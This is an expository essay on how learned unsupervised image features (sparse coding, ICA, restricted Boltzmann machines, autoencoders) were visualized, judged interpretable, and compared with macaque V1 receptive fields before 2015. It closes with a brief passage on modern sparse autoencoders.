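# How learned unsupervised features were visualized and judged interpretable before 2015

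## Unsupervised features and why researchers inspected them

In unsupervised feature learning, a model learns recurring patterns from unlabelled data. Between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, much of this work used photographs. Researchers cut them into small square patches, typically 8 to 20 pixels on a side, and trained a model to reconstruct the patches or assign them a high probability. These goals do not specify edges, strokes or faces, so researchers had to work out after training what features the model had learned.

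The alternative to learning features was to design them by hand. *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes by Ng (2011), described hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers who had spent years doing this for images, sound and text. In *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) hoped that learning would save this labour and also produce good representations, which they described as separating the explanatory factors that raw data mix together. If learning achieved that separation, a single feature might mean something on its own. Researchers had much better tools for measuring whether features were useful than for judging whether they were individually meaningful.

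### Units, filters and basis functions

A patch of 10 × 10 pixels is a list of 100 brightness values, x₁ to x₁₀₀. A unit is one hidden element of the network. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

aᵢ = f(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ)

Ng's notes use the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the output between 0 and 1; a unit is "active" when its output is close to 1. A unit's 100 weights, one per pixel, make up its filter, which one can draw as a 10 × 10 picture with positive weights bright and negative weights dark. If the unit takes pixels directly as input, the picture shows exactly which patch of limited size (Σⱼ xⱼ² ≤ 1) produces the highest output, because that patch is the filter rescaled to the limit.

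A basis function is the pattern that a feature adds when the model rebuilds the patch, and it can look quite different from the filter. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, set out the relation for a linear model. A patch x is a weighted sum of basis functions, x = As, where the basis functions are the columns of the matrix A and the weights s vary from patch to patch. The filters are the rows of a second matrix W, which recovers the weights by u = Wx. Perfect recovery requires W to be the inverse of A. Each filter therefore depends on all the basis functions, because it has to respond to its own basis function and give zero for every other.

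The term receptive field comes from neuroscience, where it means the part and pattern of the input a cell responds to. Physiologists find it by experiment because they cannot read a cell's weights, but the same experiment works on a model. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field showed their 1996 model single spots at every position and recorded how each feature responded. The resulting maps were very similar to the basis functions but not identical, mainly because the model's penalty on having many active features made each one more selective.

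### The main models

That preference is the defining idea of sparse coding. Olshausen and Field assumed that a small number of patterns out of a large set suffice to describe any one natural image. They looked for basis functions φᵢ and coefficients aᵢ that minimise

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where I is the image patch and the first sum runs over its pixels. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges a cost for activity, λ sets its weight, and σ is a scaling constant. One choice for S is log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, two coefficients of 1 each cost 2 log 2, about 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2 with the other at zero costs log 3, about 1.10. The sum of squares is the same in both cases, so the cost favours loading the activity onto one feature. Training alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch and slightly adjusting the basis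 functions.

An autoencoder replaces the search for coefficients with a single pass through a network: one layer of units encodes the patch and a second layer rebuilds it. Ng's sparse version minimises, apart from a small penalty on large weights,

J = average of ½‖x̂ − x‖² + β Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

Here x̂ is the reconstructed patch, ρ̂ⱼ is the average output of unit j over the training data, and ρ is a low target such as 0.05. The bracketed term is zero when ρ̂ⱼ equals ρ and grows as they differ, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Ng's penalty depends on how active each unit is across the whole dataset, whereas Olshausen and Field's depends on how many features are used to represent a single patch.

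Four other models recur in the literature. Independent component analysis (ICA) learns linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent of one another as possible, a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Hinton, 2010) defines a restricted Boltzmann machine as a model that assigns a probability to every joint setting of its visible units (the pixels) and its hidden units, with connections only between the two groups. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes the other two models. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines in which each new machine is trained on the hidden values of the one below, whose weights stay fixed. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted patch, for instance one with some pixels set to zero, and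 is trained to reconstruct the clean original.

### Whitening

Most of these models were trained on preprocessed photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and slow changes of shading account for most of the variance, so a model that minimises squared error learns blurry gradients first. Whitening removes this imbalance. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, describe it as rotating the data onto their principal components, which are perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated, and then rescaling each axis so that all have the same variance. In photographs, this boosts fine detail. Olshausen and Field whitened their images with a filter whose strength rises with spatial frequency and then falls at the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts.

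Whitening removes pairwise correlations from data, and rotating the whitened data does not bring them back, so these correlations give no reason to prefer one set of axes, or features, over another. ICA and sparse coding learn their features from the statistical structure that remains after whitening. Simoncelli and Olshausen show a whitened photograph in which lines and contours are still clearly visible.

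Whitening also makes the pictures harder to interpret. A filter learned on whitened patches shows how a unit weights whitened pixels. Multiplying the filter by the whitening matrix shows how the unit weights the original pixels, and the resulting picture looks different. Bell and Sejnowski drew both versions, along with the basis functions, which looked the same as the filters only on whitened data. The caption "learned filters" can therefore refer to several different images of one feature.

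### The Gabor function

The usual yardstick for a learned filter is the Gabor function, a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, fitted it to cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys in this form:

h(x′,y′) = A exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) cos(2πf x′ + φ)

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ
y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

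The picture is a small patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges. Changing x₀ and y₀ moves the patch, and θ rotates it. The amplitude A sets the contrast, and the frequency f sets how fine the stripes are. The width of the envelope across the stripes, σ₁, determines how many are visible, and σ₂ determines how long they are. When σ₁ is small compared with the width of a stripe, only a blob is left. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the envelope. At φ = 0 the pattern is symmetric, with a bright stripe between two darker ones. At φ = π/2 a bright stripe lies beside a dark one, as at the edge of an object.

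Olshausen and Field's basis functions had roughly this appearance, and "Gabor-like" became a standard description of a filter that had turned out well.

### Why researchers looked

Researchers could not judge a model of unlabelled patches by counting errors, as they could with labelled data, and they often could not compute the probability that the model gave to new data. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, that probability is a fraction whose denominator sums over every joint setting of the visible and hidden units, and a machine with 500 hidden units trained on binary images of 28 × 28 pixels has 2¹²⁸⁴ such settings. Approximations existed, and Hinton recommends one, but people commonly printed out the reconstruction error during training. Hinton calls it a very poor measure of progress. A machine with large weights can reproduce its input almost unchanged, and so score well, even when the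 images it would generate by itself are nothing like the data. He advises researchers to "Use it but don't trust it" and to draw pictures, including pictures of each hidden unit's weights.

A firmer test was to train a classifier on the learned features and count its errors on labelled examples. Erhan and colleagues chose their networks' settings this way for handwritten digits, but for natural image patches they had no such objective criterion and used reconstruction error instead. Classification accuracy, however, measures the system as a whole. If a linear classifier reads the outputs of 400 units, those outputs can be replaced with any 400 invertible linear mixtures of them, and a classifier with suitably adjusted weights will make exactly the same decisions, even though each new feature may be uninterpretable. Researchers therefore had to inspect individual units directly to learn about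 them.

Inspecting features also helped with debugging, but Ng warns that a program with errors in its learning rule can still produce results that look surprisingly reasonable.

### What "interpretable" could mean

Researchers used "interpretable" and "meaningful" loosely, for at least three different claims. One was that a feature looks like something a person can name. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained a network on handwritten digits and described many of the resulting patterns as pen strokes. Another was that a feature resembles a brain cell. The same paper likens its first-layer filters for natural images to cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and compares its second-layer units with recordings from the next area, V2. A third was that a unit responds steadily to one thing while everything else about the input changes, as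 a face detector should when the face moves or turns.

One of these claims can be true of a filter when the others are not. A Gabor filter has a name, an edge or bar detector, and it resembles many cells in V1. But its response is not steady, because sliding a matching set of stripes sideways by half a period, a distance of 1/(2f), changes the sign of the filter's weighted sum. A filter can also resemble V1 cells without being an edge detector, since some of the monkey cells that Ringach recorded had receptive fields shaped like round blobs. Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others, and papers did not always keep them separate.

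### Four questions for any such claim

The strength of a claim of this kind depends partly on who chose the units shown. Bell and Sejnowski printed a selection of their filters in one figure and all 144 in another, so readers can check the selection. Lee and colleagues excluded some second-layer units before comparing the rest with V2. They tuned a set of random blurry patterns so that about 5% of the units responded maximally to them, and these were the units they excluded. They did so because the physiologists whose protocol they followed had also concentrated on cells that respond to lines and angles, but the comparison therefore doesn't cover the whole second layer.

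Judging a feature also requires knowing how its picture or score was made. Olshausen and Field stretched every basis function to fill the grey scale, which makes a faint feature look as strong as any other. Hinton later warned that using different scales for different units "can be very misleading".

In most cases, the researchers themselves judged by eye whether features were interpretable. Ng presented a grid of 100 pictures and reported that the units had learned to detect edges at different positions and orientations, leaving readers to decide whether they agreed. Erhan and colleagues compared three ways of visualizing a unit, regretted that they had no objective measure for choosing between them, and preferred the one whose results seemed more visually interesting.

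The comparison that early papers most often omitted was with random or untrained features. Olshausen and Field did make it for kurtosis, which measures how strongly a distribution piles up near zero with occasional large values, and so serves as an index of sparseness. Their coefficients had a kurtosis of 20 after training. With random basis functions it was already 7.0, because the cost function pushes activity towards zero whatever the basis functions look like, so learning accounted for only part of the final value.

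### Modern sparse autoencoders

In the 2020s researchers took up sparse autoencoders again, this time training them on the internal activations of another network, usually a language model, to find out what that network represents. As in Ng's example, the autoencoder learns to rebuild its input from a code in which few elements are active at once. Researchers call these elements latents, and there may be millions of them, compared with the 100 units in Ng's example. The input is now a list of perhaps several thousand activation values rather than a patch of brightness values, so it has no spatial arrangement that would make a picture. Researchers can still write down a latent's weights or compute the input that activates it most strongly, but both are columns of numbers. They therefore look at the passages of text that the language model was processing when the latent was active, and often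 have a second language model describe what the passages have in common.

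## Pictures of the learned weights

Researchers usually offered a grid of small grey tiles, one per unit, as evidence that a model had learned something meaningful. Making such a grid requires several decisions, some of which change what a reader would conclude, even though the result looks like a direct print of the weights.

### Making the grid

For grey patches, each tile shows a unit's weights at the positions of their pixels. Colour photographs need three weights per pixel, one for each colour channel. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) trained restricted Boltzmann machines on 32 × 32 colour images and drew the weights in colour. Green areas in these tiles mark strong positive weights on the green channel, and purple areas mark strong negative ones, because high red and blue values with a low green value produce purple.

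Researchers converted weights learned on whitened patches back to the original pixels in two ways. Bell and Sejnowski multiplied each filter by the whitening matrix, which gives a filter for the original pixels. Lee and colleagues (2008) multiplied each unit's weights by the inverse of the whitening matrix, which gives the basis function.

A unit's filter and basis function can look quite different, even for an image of only two pixels. Suppose the two brightness values have a correlation of 0.8. In suitable units, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) whitens them, and its inverse has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). A unit with a weight of 1 on the first whitened pixel and 0 on the second has the filter (2, −1) on the original pixels, a bright pixel beside a dark one. Its basis function is (2/3, 1/3), a bright pixel beside a fainter bright one. The neighbouring unit, which has a weight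 only on the second whitened pixel, has the basis function (1/3, 2/3). The first unit's filter needs its negative weight to give zero for that pattern, since 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0. The dark pixel in the filter therefore cancels the overlap between the two basis functions and doesn't correspond to anything dark in the images. Bell and Sejnowski's pictures show the same effect on a larger scale. Their filters occupy small parts of the patch, while the matching basis functions extend across it and look like edges that a patch of that size might contain.

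Many researchers set the contrast of each tile separately, dividing its weights by the largest absolute value among them so that every tile reached full black or full white. A strong filter with weights 2, −1, 0 and 1 and a weak one with weights 0.002, −0.001, 0 and 0.001 both become 1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so their tiles look identical. On a shared scale with white fixed at 2, the weak filter's largest weight would be only 0.001 of the way from mid-grey to white. That is far less than one step on a screen with 256 grey levels, so the tile would be plain grey. Scaling each tile separately can therefore make a unit whose weights have hardly changed from their small random starting values appear as bold texture.

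During training, Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of every basis function so that all the coefficients had the same variance. A longer basis function therefore contributed more to the reconstructed images. Their printed figure does not show these differences in length, because they stretched each tile to the full grey scale.

A shared scale can also hide differences between weights. In *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2009), Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues printed every weight below −3 as black and every weight above 3 as white. For one machine with much larger weights, they took the honest but rare step of printing the same filters a second time, with the limits at −30 and 30. Weights of 5 and 25 are equally white in the first version. In the second, a weight of 3 is only a tenth of the way from mid-grey to white.

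Principal components are ordered from largest variance to smallest, but most learned features have no order. Bell and Sejnowski point out that their model can recover the underlying causes of an image only up to reordering and rescaling. Rescaling includes multiplication by −1, which swaps black and white. In a linear model like theirs, a reader therefore can't learn anything about images from a tile's place in the grid or from which side of an edge is bright.

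### Edges in photographs

Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The functions settled after about 400,000 patches. Olshausen and Field described them as localized (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented, and bandpass (tuned to a limited range of stripe widths). The vast majority were localized, and the exceptions were those for the lowest frequencies. They also claimed that the set as a whole covered all positions, orientations and scales, and supported this by plotting each function's position and orientation. The paper's main interest was the functions' resemblance to cells in the visual cortex.

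Their picture is convincing mostly because of the one printed beside it, which shows the 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches. These components extend over the whole patch, and most don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. A few of the leading ones look oriented, but Olshausen and Field explain that this comes from combining a few low-frequency waves in a square patch, not from oriented objects in the photographs. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, and an edge is a place where the phases of many waves line up. Scrambling the phases while keeping the amplitudes removes the edges and makes the image look like cloudy noise, yet principal components computed from such noise look identical to those from photographs.

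The Gabor-like look of the features that sparse coding learned from photographs reflects the photographs, at least as Olshausen and Field had preprocessed them. They also ran the algorithm on three sets of artificial images, made from single pixels, full-patch gratings and overlapping Gabor functions respectively. Starting from random values each time, it recovered pixels from the first set, gratings from the second and Gabor functions from the third, so it does not produce the same pictures regardless of the data.

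Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 ICA filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, taken from four scenes with trees and leaves. On the same patches they computed principal components and the filters of a whitening transform that keeps every pixel in its place. The principal components filled the patch, while the whitening filters were single bright pixels with a dark surround, identical except for position. The ICA filters fell between these two and were local and mostly oriented, though the set included some small checkerboards and one uniform filter that measured average brightness. The outputs of the ICA filters also had a higher average kurtosis, 10.04, against 4.5 for the whitening filters and 3.74 for the principal components.

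Yet these filters did not look quite like Olshausen and Field's features. Most were very fine, and they did not cover a broad range of scales. This was partly because Bell and Sejnowski were comparing filters with basis functions, but their basis functions did not match either, since they were not localized. When they ran their algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, they obtained localized Gabor patches at several scales, much like his. The two groups had used different photographs, cost functions and preprocessing, and changing the input images removed much of the difference between their results. Their agreement on oriented, edge-like features is solid, but finer properties, such as the features' size and how far they spread, depend partly on how the data were prepared.

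### Strokes in handwritten digits

Researchers described the features learned from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits as "strokes" rather than "edges". In 2008 Lee and colleagues reduced the digit images to 69 whitened principal components, trained a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine with 200 hidden units on them, and translated the weights back into pixels to draw the tiles, many of which they likened to strokes. They obtained similar results without whitening, and noted that the finding was consistent with earlier work by Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues. That work, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, used a different algorithm, with a linear encoder and decoder and a step between them that forces the code to be sparse.

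Agreement between algorithms is some evidence that the strokes come from the digits. But "many" is imprecise, and nobody specified how long or thin a blob must be to count as a stroke. Larochelle and colleagues, who also trained on MNIST, described their filters more cautiously. They reported that a restricted Boltzmann machine and an autoencoder, each with 250 hidden units, both learned local features, and that the autoencoder also learned high-frequency patterns spread over the whole image. When they changed the probability distribution that the Boltzmann machine assumed for pixel values, the same digits produced filters they called strikingly different. Whether a model learns strokes from handwriting therefore depends partly on its modelling assumptions.

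### Deeper layers as weighted sums

A unit in the second layer of a network has no weights on pixels. It reads the outputs of first-layer units, and a grid of those weights would mean nothing to the eye. In 2008 Lee and colleagues drew such a unit as a weighted sum of the pictures one layer down:

Pₖ = Σⱼ Vₖⱼ φⱼ

Here φⱼ is the picture of first-layer unit j, and Vₖⱼ is the weight that connects it to second-layer unit k. If unit k has large weights on a horizontal bar and a vertical bar that touch, Pₖ looks like a corner. The network had 400 first-layer units trained on patches of 14 × 14 pixels. The authors showed each second-layer picture beside the few first-layer pictures with the strongest connections, so that readers could see what the unit combined. Some units combined bars along one line, and others combined bars that met at an angle.

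*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to a third layer and to much larger images. A convolutional network applies every filter at all positions in the image, so it does not need to learn the same edge separately for each place. Between layers, a pooling step merges each small block of neighbouring positions into one unit, which is on if any position in the block is on. The first layer, trained on natural scenes, had 24 filters of 10 × 10 pixels and learned oriented edges, but only with a penalty that kept activity sparse.

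The pictures that made the paper well known came from the next experiment. The authors kept this first layer and trained two more on photographs from Caltech-101, a collection sorted into 101 object categories. They used up to 100 images from a single category at a time, with 40 features in the second layer and 24 in the third. They report that for faces, cars, elephants and chairs, the second-layer pictures correspond to parts of the object and the third layer combines these parts into larger structures. They also trained one network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and airplanes. Its second layer contained some parts specific to one category and some shared by several, and its third layer was more specific to individual objects.

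These results are striking because the network had no labels for parts, but somebody had already sorted the photographs, and a network trained only on faces can learn little else. A footnote in the paper explains that the images were unlabelled in the sense that nobody had marked the object's position. *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011) is more exact, describing the network as learning object parts "without knowing the position of the objects and the object-parts" rather than "in an unsupervised setting", as the earlier paper put it. The mixed network is the better test, because it had to separate faces from cars using the images alone.

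The 2009 paper reported measurements as well as pictures. For networks trained on faces, motorbikes and cars, the authors measured how well each single feature distinguished its own category from the other two. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a feature responds more strongly to every image of the category than to any other image.

| Average score per feature | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
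|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third layer | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The large rise from layer to layer shows that the deeper features are specific to a category, but it does not establish that any of them detects a part. A feature that responded to the outline of a whole head, or to some background common in portraits, could score just as well as one that responded to noses. The evidence that the features detect parts is still the appearance of the weighted sums.

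### Objections to the weighted sum

Erhan and colleagues raised three objections to this method in 2009. The most practical is that nobody knows how many lower filters to include. They used 100 per unit when they applied the method, and called that choice subjective. Lee and colleagues had used the top three in one of their 2008 figures.

Leaving out the weaker connections can also mislead. For example, a unit might receive input from 400 first-layer units, with a weight of 1 on three of them and 0.1 on the other 397. A picture made from the top three would look clean, but their squared weights add up to 3, while those of the rest add up to 3.97. If the first-layer outputs vary independently and by equal amounts, the omitted connections account for more than half of the variation in the unit's input. This was less of a problem for Lee and colleagues, because most second-layer weights in their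 2008 network were very small and only a few were large. The same can't be assumed of a network trained without sparsity.

The most basic objection is that a weighted sum of pictures leaves out the nonlinearity between the layers. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 10 on a horizontal-bar unit and 10 on a vertical-bar unit, each with an output of 0 or 1. If the second-layer unit's constant is −15, its total input is 5 when both bars are present and −5 when only one is, so it detects the corner. If the constant is −5, one bar is enough to give a total of 5, so the unit detects either bar. The weighted sum shows the same corner in both cases because it ignores the constant. Pooling in a convolutional network makes the problem worse, since the picture doesn't show how far each lower-layer feature may shift.

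Erhan and colleagues also worked out when the weighted sum should be accurate. The change to the input that raises a second-layer unit's activation fastest is

Σⱼ vⱼ sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) wⱼ

where wⱼ is the filter of first-layer unit j, sⱼ its current output and vⱼ its connection to the unit above. This is the weighted sum, apart from the factor sⱼ(1 − sⱼ). If all the first-layer outputs are near 0.5, that factor is about 0.25 everywhere and the two directions agree. At an output of 0.02, which was the average that Lee and colleagues aimed for in their first layer, it is about 0.02. In a sparse network most outputs are near zero while a few are not, so the factors differ widely. The approximation is therefore least secure in the kind of network for which Lee and colleagues introduced the method.

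In practice, the pictures were more incomplete than false. Erhan and colleagues compared weighted sums with activation maximization, a search for the input that activates a unit most, on the second layer of a deep belief network trained on digits. The weighted sums seemed to show only parts of the patterns found by activation maximization.

### The Boltzmann machine that looked wrong

In the same paper, Erhan and colleagues warned that "appearances can be deceiving" even in first-layer pictures, which most people considered reliable. They trained a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders on 100,000 whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs. The autoencoder's first-layer filters were Gabor-like. Those of the restricted Boltzmann machine at the bottom of the deep belief network were not, and they wrote that they might have dismissed it as a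 bad model of natural images on that evidence. But the deep belief network's second-layer pictures, made by activation maximization, showed a mixture of Gabor-like features and gratings.

This can happen when the first layer holds information about edges in a mixed form. No single tile then looks like an edge, but the next layer can still unmix the information, because a linear mixture of features carries the same information as the features themselves. However, the authors still judged this machine by eye. They changed their minds in its favor because a different set of pictures was more attractive.

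According to a footnote, restricted Boltzmann machines can learn Gabor-like filters, as other researchers had shown, but the ones that did so in these experiments never had the lowest reconstruction error. Krizhevsky met the same conflict when he let the machine learn how much each pixel varies, which improved its reconstruction error "tremendously" but made the filters noisier. Reconstruction error is a poor measure, so neither result proves that the worse-looking filters were better. But both show that choosing a model by how its filters look can lead to a different model than choosing by reconstruction error.

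Attractive first-layer pictures could also mislead. Lee and colleagues reported in 2008 that a non-sparse Boltzmann machine sometimes learned oriented edges, given long training and careful settings. But a second layer on top of it learned few corners. Only 2% of its units responded best to a pair of edges 60 to 120 degrees apart, compared with 17% in the sparse version.

Krizhevsky's thesis is unusually open about how researchers used such pictures during the work. A first machine with 8,000 hidden units, trained on two million images, produced filters that the thesis calls "meaningless". Removing the 1,000 least important directions of variation from the data did not help, but training on patches of 8 × 8 pixels produced edge detectors, which Krizhevsky described as the type of filter "we were looking for". Training on full-sized images succeeded later. On unwhitened images, the filters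 went through a long stage in which each one copied a single point of the image before they turned into edges. Anyone who had stopped at that stage would have concluded that the model learns nothing of interest. Conversely, researchers who adjust a model until edges appear can no longer treat the edges as an independent discovery. Krizhevsky did have other evidence, since the learned features were more useful to a classifier than raw pixels.

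### Which units the figures show

The strength of a grid as evidence also depends on how its tiles were selected. The information about selection in the captions and accompanying text varies widely.

| Work | Figure | Units shown |
|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field | Principal components | The "full set" of 64 |
| Olshausen and Field | Basis functions | "The learned basis functions" of a system of 192 |
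| Olshausen and Field | Receptive fields mapped with spots | The last row of the grid only |
| Bell and Sejnowski | Comparison of filter types | "Selected", with row numbers |
| Bell and Sejnowski | ICA filters | All 144 |
| Lee and colleagues (2008) | First layer, photographs | All 400 |
| Lee and colleagues (2008) | Second layer, photographs | 200, no selection rule |
| Lee and colleagues (2009) | Object parts | "The" second- and third-layer features, no selection rule |
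| Larochelle and colleagues | Digit filters | A "random subset" of 250 |
| Erhan and colleagues | All three layers | 36 or 144 per layer, no selection rule |
| Krizhevsky | Point filters | "A random sample" |
| Krizhevsky | Edge filters, unwhitened images | "A sample", 64 of 10,000 |

Most papers of the 1990s showed every unit's weights, which was easy because the models were small. With 10,000 units this was no longer practical, and it began to matter whether the units shown were chosen at random. If 64 tiles drawn at random all look like edges, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the model's units look like anything else. If somebody picked the 64 tiles, the figure proves only that the model has at least 64 such units. Krizhevsky called the selection "random" for the failed point filters but not for the edges, and a reader can't tell whether that was an accident of wording.

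Researchers can also select which object categories to show, as well as which units. In 2009, Lee and colleagues showed object parts for four individual categories and reported that the method had worked for most of the others in Caltech-101, but they did not say how many or how they judged success.

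## Comparing filters with cells of the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field, like Bell and Sejnowski, compared their results with simple cells in V1. A simple cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of the light falling on different parts of its receptive field, so a physiologist can describe the cell with a map of positive and negative weights, much as a tile describes a unit. Researchers judged the resemblance by eye until they measured the same properties in filters and in cells, so the early comparisons depended more on what a researcher found meaningful than they seemed to.

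### Turning the resemblance into numbers

Olshausen and Field had reported bandwidths and aspect ratios close to those of real cells. In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) compared whole distributions of such properties. They used ICA filters rather than basis functions because a filter, like a cell, computes a response from an image.

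Researchers calculated each filter's amplitude spectrum, which gives the strength of its response to stripes of every width and orientation. The peak of the spectrum gives the filter's preferred spatial frequency and orientation. The frequency bandwidth is the distance between the two frequencies, one on each side of the peak, at which the response falls to half its maximum. If these are 2 and 4 cycles per degree, the bandwidth is one octave, a factor of two. The orientation bandwidth is measured in degrees in the same way, by turning the stripes while keeping their frequency fixed.

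Measuring a filter's length and width requires its envelope without the stripes. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf made a second version of each filter with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a period, squared both versions, added the squares and took the square root. Because cos² + sin² = 1, the stripes cancel and the bell-shaped envelope remains. The length is the envelope's extent at half height along the stripes, the width is its extent at half height across them, and the aspect ratio is length divided by width.

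Van Hateren and van der Schaaf took the logarithm of the brightness values in 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. Each run of ICA used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive photographs, and each histogram of a filter property combined the results of 33 to 160 runs. The cell data came from published recordings from macaque monkeys by De Valois and colleagues and by Parker and Hawken. The researchers then used a χ² test to check whether the filter and cell histograms of a property could have come from the same distribution.

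| Property | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Frequency bandwidth | No significant difference (p > 0.26) |
| Orientation bandwidth | No significant difference (p > 0.18) |
| Length | No significant difference in shape (p > 0.68) |
| Aspect ratio | No significant difference (p > 0.47) |
| Peak spatial frequency | Clear mismatch (p far below 0.001) |

ICA filters and simple cells differ greatly in the stripe widths they prefer. Simple cells cover many widths, while the ICA filters clustered near the finest stripes the pixel grid could carry. The grid also affected orientation. ICA produced too many horizontal and vertical filters, even after van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred direction from the photographs. They suspected that the mismatch in stripe width came from using still images, since a preliminary analysis of video gave many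 filters for coarse stripes.

### The choices behind the match

In the early runs, about 30% of the filters had no orientation. They covered only a few pixels and had about equal power in all four corners of the spectrum. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf considered them an artefact of the pixel grid and left them out. In later runs, they first discarded the least important directions of variation in the data, keeping 240 of 324, and every resulting filter had an orientation. Both procedures gave very similar histograms, so the exclusion did not create the match in bandwidths. But the comparison could not test whether ICA produces the right share of oriented filters, because both procedures removed the non-oriented ones beforehand.

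The length histogram needed a different adjustment. A camera pixel has no fixed equivalent in a monkey's eye, so van Hateren and van der Schaaf stretched the model's length axis until it fitted the recordings well. The test therefore compares only the shapes of two single-peaked curves whose positions they had already aligned. They stated this openly. The position was equally arbitrary for peak frequency, but no alignment could have made those histograms match.

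### Why failing to reject a match is weak evidence

A result of p > 0.26 means that if the two distributions were identical, differences at least as large as those observed would occur more than 26% of the time. It does not give the probability that the distributions are identical. A test on few cells, or with wide error bars, will miss almost any difference between two roughly similar distributions.

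Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the standard deviation across image sets as the model's error, instead of the much smaller standard error of the mean, because different scenes produced different filters. Photographs of a waterside with grass and reeds, for instance, gave a noticeably different set from photographs taken inside a wood. If a bin held 30% of the filters and 20 of 100 recorded cells, the error on the cells would be √20, or about 4.5 percentage points. If the filters' share had a standard deviation of 8 points across sets, the combined error would be 9.2 points, nearly as large as the 10-point gap. Using the standard error over 40 sets (8/√40, or about 1.3 points) would reduce the combined error to 4.7 points, less than half the gap.

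This choice is defensible, since nobody knows which scenes shaped a monkey's cortex, but it makes the test lenient. The more the model's output varies from one set of scenes to another, the harder the model is to reject.

A more informative method is to report how far apart the distributions are and compare that distance with a difference generally regarded as large. In *Independent components of color natural scenes resemble V1 neurons*, Caywood, Willmore and Tolhurst (2004) trained 432 ICA filters on colour patches and compared their colour preferences with those of 96 recorded V1 cells. Their yardstick was the distance between recorded cells with and without an orientation preference, which physiologists generally treat as different classes.

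The filters' colour preferences initially looked little like those of the cells. Caywood and colleagues then imitated the limits of the original experiment, for instance by adding noise and by testing each filter's colour response only with the stripes that had produced its strongest response in black and white. After correcting for such biases, they found a resemblance. The corrections are reasonable, but researchers have more reason to look for biases when the results don't match.

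### The variety of real receptive fields

Comparing one property at a time can also hide a difference in overall shape. In 2002 Ringach compared complete two-dimensional maps of receptive fields. To make them, Ringach showed anaesthetised macaques a rapid sequence of gratings with random frequencies, orientations and phases, and calculated from each cell's spikes how strongly each grating contributed to its receptive field. Eye movements of even 2 minutes of arc would have seriously blurred the maps, so Ringach discarded the 37 of 107 measurements that showed signs of instability, leaving 70 cells.

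After fitting a Gabor function to each map, Ringach multiplied the two widths of the envelope by the frequency of the stripes:

nₓ = σ₁f and n_y = σ₂f

These numbers give the size of the envelope in units of the stripe period. They do not change when a receptive field moves, turns, grows or shrinks as a whole, so they describe only its shape. A round blob lies near (0, 0), and a field with many long stripes lies far from that point. The cells were spread along a curve from blobs to fields with several stripes.

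The models did not reproduce this spread. Ringach analysed ICA filters supplied by van Hateren and sparse-coding receptive fields supplied by Olshausen. The ICA filters were nearly identical apart from position, orientation and size. The sparse-coding fields varied more, but most had more stripes than the cells' receptive fields. Neither model produced many blobs.

The 1998 histograms could easily miss blobs. A blob responds to uniform light, so its response never falls to half its peak at low frequencies, and it has no frequency bandwidth by the definition used there. The aspect ratios also relied on an assumed width, because Parker and Hawken had measured only the width of a cell's central stripe. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf assumed that the whole envelope was about three times as wide. For a Gabor function, the envelope's width at half height is 2.35σ₁ and one stripe is 1/(2f) wide,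 so their ratio is about 4.7nₓ, where nₓ = σ₁f. A ratio of 3 requires an nₓ of about 0.64, but at least half of Ringach's cells had an nₓ of 0.43 or less, which gives a ratio of about 2 or less. If the earlier cells were similar, the assumption overestimated the widths of many of them and so lowered their aspect ratios.

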